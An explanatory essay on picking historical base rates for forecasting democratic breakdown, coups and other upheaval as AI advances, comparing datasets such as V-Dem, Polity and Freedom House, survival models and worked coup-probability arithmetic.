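# Choosing historical base rates for forecasting political upheaval driven by AI

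## What a base rate is, and why AI makes one hard to choose

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in a stated set of past cases. Political forecasters like to start from one because the details of a crisis can be vivid and misleading. To judge whether a government will fall, they first look up how often governments like it have fallen, then ask what is unusual about this one. The same method applies to the political effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but even the first step, choosing which past cases to count, is difficult.

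Take one question. How likely is an established democracy to stop being one within ten years, as AI advances?

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, whose several thousand country experts rate political systems year by year, is a natural source of base rates. Daniel Treisman's *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) counts 40 failures of democracy in V-Dem's data between 2000 and 2018. About 95 democracies existed in a typical year, so the rate was a little over 2% a year, or about 20% over a decade. The paper also estimates the risk for a country with the income and political history of the United States at 0.07% a year, or 0.7% over a decade. A January 2025 V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg covers only democracies already in marked decline. Of the 49 such declines that had reached a known outcome since 1994, 41 (84%) ended in the breakdown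 of democracy.

So the answer is 0.7%, 20% or 84%, depending on which set of countries the forecaster uses, and all three figures are calculated correctly. The United States fits all three sets because it is a democracy, it is a rich and old one, and *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the countries now in decline.

### Base rates, hazards and the outside view

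The reference class of a base rate is the set of past cases used to calculate it. People often confuse the two. *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, lists several other terms that people use interchangeably with "base rate", including "prior probability" and "outside view".

Researchers usually count political events in country-years, each of which is one country observed for one year. The event is often the end of a regime, meaning the rules by which a country chooses its leaders and keeps them in office, which can outlast any one leader. The hazard is the probability that a regime in place at the start of a period ends during it. If the yearly hazard *h* stays constant, the chance of an ending within ten years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^10. A yearly hazard of 2.2% therefore gives about 20% over a decade rather than 22%, because a regime that ends in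 the third year can't end again in the seventh.

The outside view is forecasting from the record of similar cases, and the inside view is forecasting from the details of the case at hand. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces the distinction, which he drew with Amos Tversky, to a textbook project in 1970s Israel. After a year of work, the team members' private guesses of how much longer they needed clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess, which was in line with the rest. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls a figure like Fox's a baseline prediction, meaning what you would predict about a case if you knew only its category.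 You then adjust that prediction using whatever else you know. Kahneman also calls the accuracy of Fox's figure a fluke, so the story illustrates the method but isn't evidence for it.

"Outside view" has since taken on broader meanings. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo collected uses ranging from trend extrapolation to deference to experts to a feeling that an idea sounds weird, and complained that people rely on the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to justify them all. One reader replied that the broad distinction is still useful, which may well be true in conversation, but counting regimes requires the narrow sense of reference-class forecasting.

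### The reference class problem

Fox had to decide which teams counted as similar. Sometimes a choice like that hardly matters, because the options give similar rates. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of forecasting course notes, considers a question asked in November 2021, whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. American presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Excluding the five who left office earlier in a term than Biden had already reached raises the figure to 92%. Mortality tables for a man of Biden's age give 85%.

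In some cases, the answer depends on which group you choose for the base rate. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a philosophers' example about a rodeo. Of all the people there, 99% got in without paying, but only 10% of the boy scouts and 33% of the Canadians did. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout present. What is the probability that he sneaked in?

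John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. Any single thing has indefinitely many properties, so it belongs to indefinitely many classes, and the event being forecast may have a different frequency in each. In 1949, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That helps when one class sits inside another, but it doesn't help with Alfred, because neither the scouts nor the Canadians contain the other group and there are no statistics on Canadian scouts. The forecaster also can't just keep narrowing the class, because, as Roth and Tolbert point out, a class of people identical to Alfred in every respect is empty. The forecaster has to ignore some differences, and finite data do not determine which ones.

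Philosophers long treated the reference class problem as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as frequency in a class. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argued that the other main accounts of probability face it too, at least in any version informative enough to guide action. Hájek's remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, there is no such thing as the probability that a democracy fails, only the probability that it fails given that it is rich, or given that it is in decline. This clarifies what the probabilities mean, but Hájek concedes that it doesn't settle which one to act on.

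The opening question has the same structure as Alfred's case. Rich old democracies are one class and democracies in decline are another, and neither contains the other. Treisman found that no democracy had ever failed at an income above about $26,000 a head or after more than 52 years, leaving aside foreign occupations and one rating of the United States in 2020 that Treisman disputes. In V-Dem's record, however, most declining democracies have failed. A forecaster would ideally use the overlap between the two classes, but it contains very few cases. They include an earlier American decline, which Nord and Lindberg count as one that democracy survived, and the current declines in the United States, Britain and Italy, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

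The two records are at least compatible. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) treats democratic survival as a two-stage process in which a democracy may avoid decline altogether, or enter decline and still avoid breakdown. Most of the protection seems to lie in the first stage. By Nord and Lindberg's count, 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994. The 84% breakdown rate applies only to countries already in decline, and it is probably too high even for them. Fifteen of the 64 declines since 1994 had no known outcome, and if democracy survived all 15, the rate would drop to 64%. V-Dem's method also registers a decline only once a country has lost more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so declines stopped before that point are not counted.

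This freedom to choose a reference class is easy to abuse. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election, partly because no candidate it classed as media-friendly but obviously unelectable had ever won. The course notes recommend using the simplest classes available, or averaging over many so that no one choice dominates. This is sensible, but an average of rates as far apart as 0.7% and 84% doesn't describe any particular country.

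Roth and Tolbert are more hopeful about forecasts made in bulk. If two models both fit the known statistics but disagree about a large group of cases, the forecaster can check what happened in that group and correct at least one of them. A researcher with thousands of country-years can do this, but someone with a single question about one country and a new technology has no such group to check.

### Collapse, entrenchment and institutional breakdown

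"Political upheaval" covers different outcomes, and a rate for one is a poor guide to the others.

Regime collapse means the existing rules for choosing leaders stop operating, as when a coup removes an elected government, an elected president ends real elections, or a dictatorship falls. Autocratic entrenchment is a change that makes an autocratic regime much harder to remove. Institutional breakdown is narrower. It means a court, legislature or election authority stops doing its job, whether or not the regime survives.

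Different kinds of upheaval put different countries at risk. Nord and colleagues counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Only the democracies can suffer a democratic breakdown, while entrenchment is possible mostly in the autocracies. An AI surveillance tool might raise the chance that an elected leader ends democracy and lower the chance that an established dictatorship falls. The two effects could cancel out in a single rate for "upheaval", and the forecaster would conclude that the tool had no effect.

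The United States in 2025 shows why institutional damage needs its own count. Nord and colleagues report that their measure of legislative constraints on the presidency fell by a third in one year, to its lowest point in over a century, while the measures of elections held steady. They still class the country as an electoral democracy, which requires free and fair multiparty elections, but no longer as a liberal democracy, which requires working checks by courts and legislature. A count of regime collapses would leave out this decline, even though V-Dem's data, which go back to 1789, contain only 35 larger one-year falls in a country's liberal democracy score. Kaufman (2025), in a working paper on backsliding, points out more generally that studies of outright democratic collapse leave out a much larger number of episodes that stop short of it.

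Forecasting entrenchment requires a record of how long past breakdowns and declines of democracy lasted. According to the V-Dem brief, democracy returned in 54% of the cases where it had broken down over the past 30 years, usually soon. But once a decline had gone on for more than a decade, no country regained its former level of democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Recoveries often didn't last either. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that almost all the countries that lost and regained democracy since 1994 failed to sustain the gain. The share of autocracies that count as temporary therefore depends a good deal on how long the forecaster tracks each country.

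### Three ways of using the past

Cyclical historians count waves of unrest and state breakdown that recur within societies over centuries. The best-known modern version is Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin's structural-demographic theory, which explains instability as the product of popular distress, rivalry among elites and state weakness. Since a full wave can take generations, the cases are few. The theory also depends on the same pressures working in much the same way in a farming kingdom and in an economy run partly by machines. Forecasters can also draw on long history without believing in cycles. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that historically grounded approaches would have highlighted the risk of backsliding, especially in the United States. That may be right, but the argument was made after the fact. The cases everyone remembers are also a bad sample.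 A contribution to *Debate: Why Democracies Survive* observes that Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany are notorious because they were so exceptional.

Researchers on regime survival instead count thousands of country-years and ask which traits went with survival. Treisman's main answers are high income, economic growth and long experience of democracy. Forecasts based on these traits assume that their link to survival stays constant, and Treisman says they hold only if current trends and mechanisms persist. The numbers are also less reliable than they look, since estimates for the United States alone differ by orders of magnitude between datasets. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, still judged the risk to American democracy "extremely low". The country remains a democracy on V-Dem's measure, so events have not refuted this forecast, but they do show that much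 can go wrong in a country even when such a forecast is correct.

Superforecasters are people whose scored predictions placed near the top of a large forecasting tournament. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, and gave the title to its top 2% of forecasters. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the project in detail. The project's training included the outside view. Superforecasters have no fixed dataset and no theory of regimes. They look for reference classes to suit each question, adjust, and are scored once the outcome is known. They have a public record of being right and wrong, which the other two groups mostly lack. But they earned it largely on questions that resolved within a year or so, and it takes some faith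 to assume they would do as well on a ten-year question about a technology without precedent.

### No past case contains advanced AI

None of the completed cases in these records involves AI that could do much of the work of governing, policing or fighting. The records include no case comparable to a coup in which machines replace soldiers who might have refused orders.

Kokotajlo's essay opens with someone claiming that the outside view is all we have for understanding the takeoff of human-level AI, since nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo replies that this is "exactly backwards", because the outside view would be powerful if there had been many takeoffs to count. That leaves analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the cases only loosely similar.

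Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for rare events, estimates the chance that an event happens next time as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of times it has happened in *n* opportunities. If a colleague has been late to both of your meetings so far, the rule gives a 25% chance that they will be on time for the third. With no opportunities, it gives 50% for any event, a figure that comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption. No democracy has yet been through advanced AI, so applying the rule only to such cases gives a 50% chance of breakdown, and the same chance of a military coup or a return to monarchy.

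So the forecaster has to use classes that match the case in some respects but not others, and the differences may be in the features that matter most. Treisman's paper includes the familiar explanation that rich democracies last because their citizens are educated and connected enough to monitor leaders and resist power grabs. If that is correct, a government that could use AI to watch and sort its population cheaply might weaken this protection while national income stayed high or even rose. A model fitted to data from before 2021 would still classify the country as safe.

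*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting method, points out that choosing a reference class requires some idea of what makes events similar. For AI, that means having a theory of how the technology affects politics. Someone who sees AI mainly as a surveillance tool will collect cases of police states, while someone who sees it mainly as a threat to jobs will collect economic depressions. Even if both count their cases honestly, they will have made the most important judgment in the forecast before counting anything.

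## Defining the event and counting past cases

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) asked members of a public forecasting site for the chance of a coup within the next six months. A page of rules defined what counted. A coup meant an illegal and overt move by some part of the state to overthrow the chief executive. The plotters had to take control of the government and the military, and keep it without immediate and significant resistance. A president who lost a fair election and refused to leave would count, but a popular uprising or a constitutional change that infringed on democracy would not.

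RAND counts Chad's 2021 change of power as a coup. After the president died in battle, the army dissolved the government and installed his son. The US government declined to call this a coup, and the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organization, marks the case as contested because the African Union doesn't recognize it as a coup. RAND listed nine African coups since 2020, including Chad's, so leaving it out would lower the recent rate by a ninth.

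### Units, windows and causes

Coup lists count removals of leaders, so they include both of Burkina Faso's coups in 2022, though a list of democratic breakdowns could include at most one of them. Datasets on democracy mostly use the country-year as their unit, which gives the Comoros the same weight as India. This weighting is right for a forecast about a single country, but it can mislead about the world as a whole. Nord and colleagues estimate that democracy in 2025 was back to its 1995 level for the average country and its 1978 level for the average person.

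The wording of the time window matters just as much. Treisman reports 40 failures of democracy between 2000 and 2018, but only 15 democracies that became autocracies between 2000 and 2020. The smaller figure apparently comes from comparing the two end years, so it leaves out countries where democracy failed and recovered, and countries that became democracies after 2000 and then failed. The answer to "Will this country's democracy break down at any time before 2036?" is therefore more likely to be yes than the answer to "Will this country be an autocracy in 2036?"

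Anyone writing a question about AI must also define what would count as AI causing the event. Madagascar's 2025 coup shows how hard that is. The RAND question resolved as yes that October, after an elite army unit announced that it had seized power. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, the same unit had helped bring the president to power in a 2009 coup, and this time it acted after weeks of protests led mostly by young people. RAND's judges only had to establish who held power at the end. They could reasonably have disagreed if asked whether the protests caused the coup.

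The safest course is to forecast the event whatever its cause and keep AI out of the resolution rule. The historical rate then applies directly, and AI becomes a reason to move the forecast up or down. A forecaster who wants AI in the question itself can ask about something observable, such as whether an official inquiry finds that plotters used AI systems in place of officers who refused orders. But that question misses cases where AI contributed indirectly, for instance by putting millions of people out of work.

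Forecasters can avoid having to decide whether AI caused a particular breakdown if they estimate two conditional probabilities. The first is the probability of a breakdown by 2036 if AI can do most office work by 2030, and the second is the probability if it can't. The difference is a rough estimate of how much AI adds to the risk, because the two worlds would differ in other ways too. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, since only one of the conditions will be met.

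### What the main datasets count

Four projects supply most counts of democratic breakdown. Polity and V-Dem score whole political systems. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates political rights and civil liberties, and researchers often treat its "free" category as a stand-in for democracy. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records which electoral conditions a country meets. The usual sources for coups are the Cline Center's Coup d'État Project and a list maintained by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. The table gives the thresholds Treisman applies to the first four sources, and the coup definitions as described by a forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site.

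| Dataset | What it records | What counts as an event | Breakdowns, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Yearly score from −10 to +10, covering political competition and limits on the executive | Score falls below 6 | 22 |
| V-Dem | Scores from 0 to 1, and four classes of regime | Country moves from either democratic class to an autocratic one | 40 |
| Freedom House | Ratings from 1 (most free) to 7 | Country stops being "free" | 22 |
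| Lexical Index | Electoral conditions, such as competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote | Country stops meeting the conditions for electoral democracy | 31 |
| Powell and Thyne | Coups | Plotters oust the leader and last seven days | n/a |
| Cline Center | Coups, including self-coups | Plotters remove the leader or end the leader's ability to govern, even if they don't take over themselves | n/a |

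Polity and Freedom House both give 22 breakdowns, but in the case list in Treisman's appendix, the two sets have only one country-year in common, Fiji in 2000. Mali appears in both, a year apart. Freedom House's 22 include Mexico in 2010, Indonesia in 2013 and Montenegro in 2015, none of which is coded as a breakdown in Polity or the Lexical Index. Polity's 22 include Russia in 2007 and Turkey in 2014.

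Yet the two scales agree closely about which countries are more democratic. Treisman reports a correlation of 0.89 between Polity's scores and Freedom House's ratings of political rights. They can still disagree about nearly every breakdown because each project counts one when a country crosses a threshold, and their thresholds differ. A forecaster who takes the base rate from one dataset and judges the outcome by another has mixed up two different events.

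The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends choosing a measure that fits the question. Expert ratings and factual indicators suit comparisons between countries and over time. Lists of individual events show how erosion happens, but are hard to combine into a figure comparable across countries.

### Coups and incumbent takeovers

Treisman's 2021 draft also sorts breakdowns by who ended democracy. A breakdown is a coup if the armed or security forces helped remove an elected government by using or threatening violence. It is an incumbent takeover if an elected leader undermined democracy from inside, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections. Coups made up 44% of breakdowns and incumbent takeovers 49% in Polity's data, compared with 23% and 76% in Freedom House's data and 51% and 39% in the Lexical Index. Foreign invasions account for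 most of the rest.

Much of the difference comes from the dates. The Polity and Lexical Index series start in the 1800s and include the decades when coups were common, while Freedom House's ratings start in 1972. Among the cases from 2000 to 2018 in Treisman's appendix, coups account for 7 of Polity's 22 breakdowns (32%) and 3 of Freedom House's 22 (14%). This smaller gap remains partly because a dataset counts a coup as a breakdown only if it already classified the country as a democracy. Polity's list includes the coups in Madagascar in 2009 and Thailand in 2014, but Freedom House apparently didn't rate either country "free" at the time.

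Treisman finds that elected leaders' share of democratic breakdowns rose because coups became much rarer, and that the rate of incumbent takeovers is not unusual by historical standards. The 76% therefore isn't evidence that elected leaders are destroying democracy more often than they used to. A forecaster who projects the share forward without looking at the rate would predict a surge in takeovers that the historical record doesn't support.

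Even sorting cases into coups and incumbent takeovers takes judgment. Treisman's appendix lists Mussolini's rise in 1922 as an incumbent takeover where it draws on Polity's notes and as a coup where it draws on the Lexical Index. Brazil in 1964 is a coup on Powell and Thyne's list but a takeover from inside in the Lexical Index. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament and suspended supreme court justices, and the National Guard then removed him. Treisman classifies the case as a takeover because the president acted first.

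Despite these borderline cases, the two types need separate rates, because AI surveillance could help a sitting leader both end democracy and catch officers plotting a coup.

### One country and several thresholds

In V-Dem's data for 2025, released in 2026, the United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 (range 0.51 to 0.62) on the liberal democracy index, which covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. It fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on the electoral democracy index. The country lost the "liberal democracy" classification it had held for more than 50 years but remained an electoral democracy. A forecast that democracy would end in the United States by the end of 2025 would therefore have been right only if "democracy" meant liberal democracy.

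Losing liberal democracy status is not very alarming by itself. Treisman's draft lists four countries that lost it in 2019 or 2020: Chile, Slovenia, Portugal and the Czech Republic. Nord and colleagues name Chile and the Czech Republic among the liberal democracies of 2025, so at least two of the four regained it within a few years. The size of the American decline, 0.18 in one year, is more informative than the change of label. It was about three times the next largest decline in the world.

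V-Dem's scores can also be slow to show some damage, because its experts rate election-specific items, such as fraud, only in election years. The American scores for 2025 on those items therefore describe the 2024 election, and V-Dem notes that this limits how far the electoral index could have fallen. A question about whether that index will fall is thus more likely to resolve "no" if it resolves between elections.

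Countries near the threshold for democracy are hard to classify reliably. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies, but that becomes a range of 74 to 95 once they allow for measurement error. A country in this gray zone can be recorded as a breakdown because two experts changed their ratings. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, including past years, so a breakdown in one release can disappear from the next. A forecasting question should therefore specify which release it uses.

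Polity judged the United States more harshly, and five years sooner. It lowered the country's score from 10 to 8 in 2016, to 7 in 2019 and to 5 in 2020, one point below its threshold for democracy. Its reasons for the last cut included a purge of "disloyalists" from the administration, the forceful response to protests, and efforts to undermine trust in elections. Treisman objects that Polity had given the country the top score for limits on the executive during the anti-communist purges of 1947 to 1956, when about 2,700 federal workers lost their jobs and 12,000 resigned. The 2020 score also implied weaker limits on the American president than on Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe, yet courts and state officials blocked the attempt to overturn the 2020 election.

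The comparisons are damaging, and Polity's score does look inconsistent with its own past practice, although the objection is convenient for Treisman, whose survival model put the yearly chance of this event at 0.04%. If the downgrade stands, democracy has failed in a country with an income of about $55,000 a head. One team's decision about one country-year would then overturn the most reassuring finding in the record, that no democracy has failed above about $26,000.

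### Have the experts become more pessimistic?

The larger worry is that experts everywhere have become harsher. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, point out that V-Dem's statistical model corrects for raters who are stricter than their colleagues, but assumes that each rater's standards stay constant over time. If all the raters give their countries lower scores because they read more alarming news about democracy, the global score falls even though democracy itself has not changed.

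To check whether democracy has declined worldwide, Little and Meng looked at facts that take little judgment to record. Ruling parties have lost elections about as often in recent years as they did in the late 1990s, and winners' vote shares have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their permitted terms 234 times, tried to evade the limit 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail rose, but the number murdered fell. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in places such as Hungary and Venezuela, but they doubt there has been a major global decline and suspect that rater bias explains at least part of the apparent one.

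Knutsen, Marquardt and other members of the V-Dem team replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argue that Little and Meng's index barely measures democracy in the countries that matter most here. Among countries above 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral scale, the correlation between the two measures is only 0.16. Modern leaders tend to weaken courts, media and civil society gradually, which may not show up in a count of lost elections. Knutsen and colleagues add that V-Dem's experts rate narrow items with defined answers, such as election violence, rather than "democracy". But they concede that V-Dem's model probably couldn't correct the scores if every expert on a country became stricter at once.

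The same group then tested whether pessimism about global democracy lowers experts' ratings of individual countries. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 experts, about a fifth of those who worked on V-Dem's ratings in 2024. Of these, 88% thought that global democracy had declined over the past decade. Half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. If pessimism carries over, this reminder should have lowered their ratings. They averaged 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 for the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

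The survey also asked about the quality of local restaurants, and on that question the reminder did make a statistically significant difference, from 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts keep their general mood out of their judgments about their own subject. That may be right, but while the experiment makes a large bias less likely, it doesn't rule out a modest one. The margin of error on the democracy result runs from −0.11 to 0.02, which includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants, and moving one question up a page is likely to affect mood much less than ten years of bad news.

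Other papers take both sides. *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (Treisman 2024) supports Little and Meng and suggests that people overrate dangers they can easily picture, but acknowledges that this hypothesis has no direct evidence. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia 2024) defends Freedom House against the suggestion that an American media echo chamber has influenced its analysts. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* takes a middle position. It predicts expert scores from observable facts and finds either no change in the average level of democracy or at most a modest decline. Little and Meng's reply to critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), notes that everyone involved agrees that some countries are backsliding.

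The dispute matters most to forecasters for slow takeovers by elected leaders, where democracy does not end on a single day. V-Dem records 40 breakdowns from 2000 to 2018, nearly twice Polity's 22. Different thresholds could explain the gap without any bias, but forecasters should run the forecast with both counts and report the range. The problem affects coups much less, because almost everyone can agree on whether soldiers have arrested a president.

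The problem could also get worse for questions about AI. Experts who read every week that AI is helping autocrats may start to lower countries' scores because of it before anything measurable has changed. A forecast that AI would harm democracy could then appear correct only because the scores had fallen.

### From counts to probabilities

Once forecasters have chosen a list and a threshold, they can calculate the basic rate by dividing the number of events by the number of country-years in which one could have happened. In V-Dem's data, the rate for a single democracy was about 2.2% a year, or about 20% over a decade.

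The same compounding applies across countries. At a rate *f*, the chance of at least one event in *T* country-years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*, whether the country-years come from one country over many years or many countries in one year. With 87 democracies, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1 − 0.978^87, or about 86%. Headlines about a democracy failing somewhere are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

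Some records give events per year for a whole region, with no natural number of trials. For these, the Poisson formula applies. If events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The formula comes from dividing a year into *n* short slices, each with a chance λ/*n* of an event. The chance of no event all year is then (1 − λ/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−λ) as *n* grows. For rare events, the Poisson formula and compounding give nearly the same result. A rate of 0.022 a year gives 19.7% over a decade by the Poisson formula and 19.9% by compounding.

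Events that have never happened need a different approach, since a rate of zero would mean they never can. Suppose a class of rich democracies has 2,000 country-years without a failure. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of 1/2,002, or about 0.05% a year. The rule of three gives an upper limit, which is the rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* of about 3/*n*, which here is 0.15% a year.

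For one country, the risk of failure over a decade is small, about 1.5% at the upper limit. But 50 such countries add up to 500 country-years in a decade. Even after 2,000 country-years without a failure, the chance of at least one failure among them in that decade is about 22% at Laplace's estimate and about 53% at the upper limit.

Both rules also assume independent trials, which country-years are not. Forty countries over fifty years make 2,000 country-years, but those countries may have shared allies, a trading system and technological changes. If the 2,000 country-years contain only as much information as 200 independent trials, the upper limit rises to 1.5% a year. Choosing the class after looking at the outcomes is a worse problem. Treisman's threshold of about $26,000 a head is the income of Hungary when it failed in 2018, the richest failure in the data. A class that starts just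 above that income has no failures by construction, so the rule of three makes the class look safer than it is.

### Working the coup question

Several forecasters on the RAND site started from base rates and posted their calculations. One used Powell and Thyne's list for 1960 to 2023 and found an average of 1.65 successful coups a year in Africa. The Poisson formula converts this to an 81% chance of at least one coup in a calendar year. The question covered six months, so the forecaster divided by two and got 40%.

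The probability of a coup in half a year comes from halving the average number of coups, not the full-year probability. At 1.65 coups a year, half a year has 0.825 expected coups, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.825), or 56%. Halving the forecaster's full-year probability of 81% gives about 40%, which is too low, since two half-years at 40% each would give a full-year probability of only 1 − 0.6², or 64%. The error arises because some years have coups in both halves.

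A second RAND forecaster guessed from a chart that 30% to 35% of six-month periods since 2000 had contained a successful coup. The first forecaster recalculated from 2000 onward, found about one coup a year and a 65% chance of at least one per year, and replied that this fit the guess. It fit only because the first forecaster had again halved the annual chance to get a six-month figure, whereas the formula gives about 39%.

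The forecaster who compared the two coup lists got about 70% from the Cline Center's data. Those data include cases that Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule excludes, such as a short-lived coup in Sudan in 1971. The forecaster then counted the share of past six-month periods in which the question would have resolved as yes, which was more useful than fitting a formula.

| Period | Powell and Thyne | Cline Center |
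|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 2024 | 53% | 66% |
| 2000 to 2024 | 39% | 49% |
| 2010s only | 29% | 45% |
| 2020 to 2024 | 85% | 83% |

This direct count agrees with the corrected arithmetic. On Powell and Thyne's list, the formula gives 56% for the period since 1960, against an actual 53%, and both figures are 39% for the period since 2000. Of the original answers, 30–35% was a slightly low guess, 70% came from a broader definition and 81% covered twice the time, so the gaps between them don't reflect a deep disagreement about African politics.

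The choice of period matters more than the choice of list. The 2010s alone give a probability of 29%, and the early 2020s give 85%. The forecaster who made the count chose 48%, close to the long-run figure, which was sensible because the 2020s had so far supplied few six-month periods. Later events support that caution. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports eleven coups in Africa from 2020 to 2025, or 1.8 a year, for which the formula gives 60%.

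The site's forecasters as a group put the probability at 53% in September 2024. The following months were quiet, and their forecast had drifted down to 28% by the last scoring period, which ended with the coup in Madagascar. A few quiet months should barely change a rate based on a record of more than sixty years. The outcome can't show who was right, because a single yes is compatible with every figure in the table.

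Another coup followed in Guinea-Bissau, and an attempt in Benin failed. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) counts two coups and one foiled coup within eight weeks. The Poisson formula assumes that one coup doesn't make the next more likely, and runs like this are a reason to doubt that assumption. If coups cluster, more six-month periods will have none and more will have several than the formula predicts for the same yearly average. Upheaval driven by AI could cluster even more, since many governments are likely to get the same systems at about the same time.

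## Statistical models of regime survival

A simple count gives every country in a reference class the same risk. For example, it assigns the rate of 2.2% a year from V-Dem's data to both Denmark and Mali. Narrowing the class to countries more like Denmark soon leaves no failures to count.

Researchers usually address this problem with survival models, keeping all the cases and estimating how much each trait, such as income or economic growth, raises or lowers the risk that a regime will end. A forecast for one country can then draw on many others that resemble it in only some respects.

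### How a survival model weights past cases

Medical researchers developed these models to study how long patients live. In Treisman's version, the patient is a democracy, and death is its fall below a dataset's threshold. The hazard in year *t* of a democracy's life is

*h*(*t*) = λ · *p* · *t*^(*p*−1) × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The first part is a Weibull curve, which describes how risk changes with age. The curve's height is set by λ and its shape by *p*. If *p* is below 1, the hazard falls as the democracy gets older, and if *p* is above 1, it rises. If *p* is 1, the hazard is constant, as the simple compounding formula assumes. The second part adjusts the curve for the country's traits. Each *x* is a trait, such as the growth rate, and each *b* is a weight the researcher estimates from past cases.

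Treisman reports e^*b* rather than *b*, so each reported figure is a multiplier on the risk of breakdown. For growth in the Polity data, it is 0.92, which means each extra percentage point of growth lowers the risk by 8% if nothing else changes. Five extra points lower it by about a third, since 0.92^5 is 0.66.

The model uses the logarithm of income, so the multiplier of 0.54 applies each time income grows by a factor of about 2.7, and a doubling of income lowers the risk by about 35%. Each extra point in the average Polity score of a country's neighbors lowers the risk by 9%, although Treisman doesn't find this effect in every dataset. Each earlier breakdown in the country's history multiplies the risk by more than four. Long experience of democracy also goes with lower risk, while a presidential system makes no clear difference.

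In the rodeo example, a model of this kind would have one multiplier for boy scouts and another for Canadians, and would apply both to Alfred. The forecaster gets an answer even though nobody has statistics on Canadian scouts. But the answer depends on the assumption that the two effects multiply, which the forecaster can't check because Alfred is the only Canadian scout at the rodeo.

### The estimated risk for the United States

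Treisman's 2021 draft estimates the yearly probability of breakdown in a country with American characteristics. It is 0.0004 (about 1 in 2,500) on Polity's definition, 0.0007 (about 1 in 1,400) on V-Dem's, 0.006 (about 1 in 170) for losing Freedom House's "free" status, and 0.0000002 (about 1 in 5 million) on the Lexical Index.

All four estimates are low, but the highest is 30,000 times the lowest. The Lexical Index figure is the least reliable. In that model, the multiplier on the logarithm of past years of democracy is about 5 in 100 trillion, which taken literally would mean that long-lived democracies almost never fail. This is probably because the model includes a democracy's age twice, once in the Weibull curve and once in this term, so the two terms can take extreme values that largely cancel out. Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously and offers them as ballpark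 estimates.

In the Polity model, democracy in Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to fail as democracy in the United States in 2018, and democracy in Chile in 1972 was 234 times as likely. Among democracies in the Polity data that failed, the lowest estimated risk was 0.0021, for Greece in 1949, which is about five times the US estimate for 2018.

The ratios are large, but the estimated probability of breakdown within a year was only 11% for Chile, which implies about 5% for Germany. A forecaster who trusted the model in 1932 would have given German democracy about a 95% chance of lasting another year. That may have been a fair estimate, because a democracy in terrible condition can still survive another year. But it makes "far safer than Weimar" a weaker reassurance than it sounds.

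The ratios also change with the model. When Treisman drops the statistically insignificant variables, Germany's ratio falls to 62 and Chile's to 154. His earlier article for Good Authority, a political science site, gave 78 and 203, with an American risk below 1 in 3,000 in 2016. The United States ranks the same relative to Germany and Chile in every version, but none supports a forecast to two significant digits.

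Treisman also calculates how bad an economic crisis would have to be to raise the American risk to Chile's level in 1972. On the Polity model, the economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year, far more than in the Great Depression. Calculating from the multipliers gives nearly the same result. The risk has to rise 234-fold, and each lost point of growth divides the risk by 0.92, so growth has to fall by ln(234)/−ln(0.92), or about 65 points, from a normal rate of two or three percent. On the V-Dem model, a 42% contraction would be enough.

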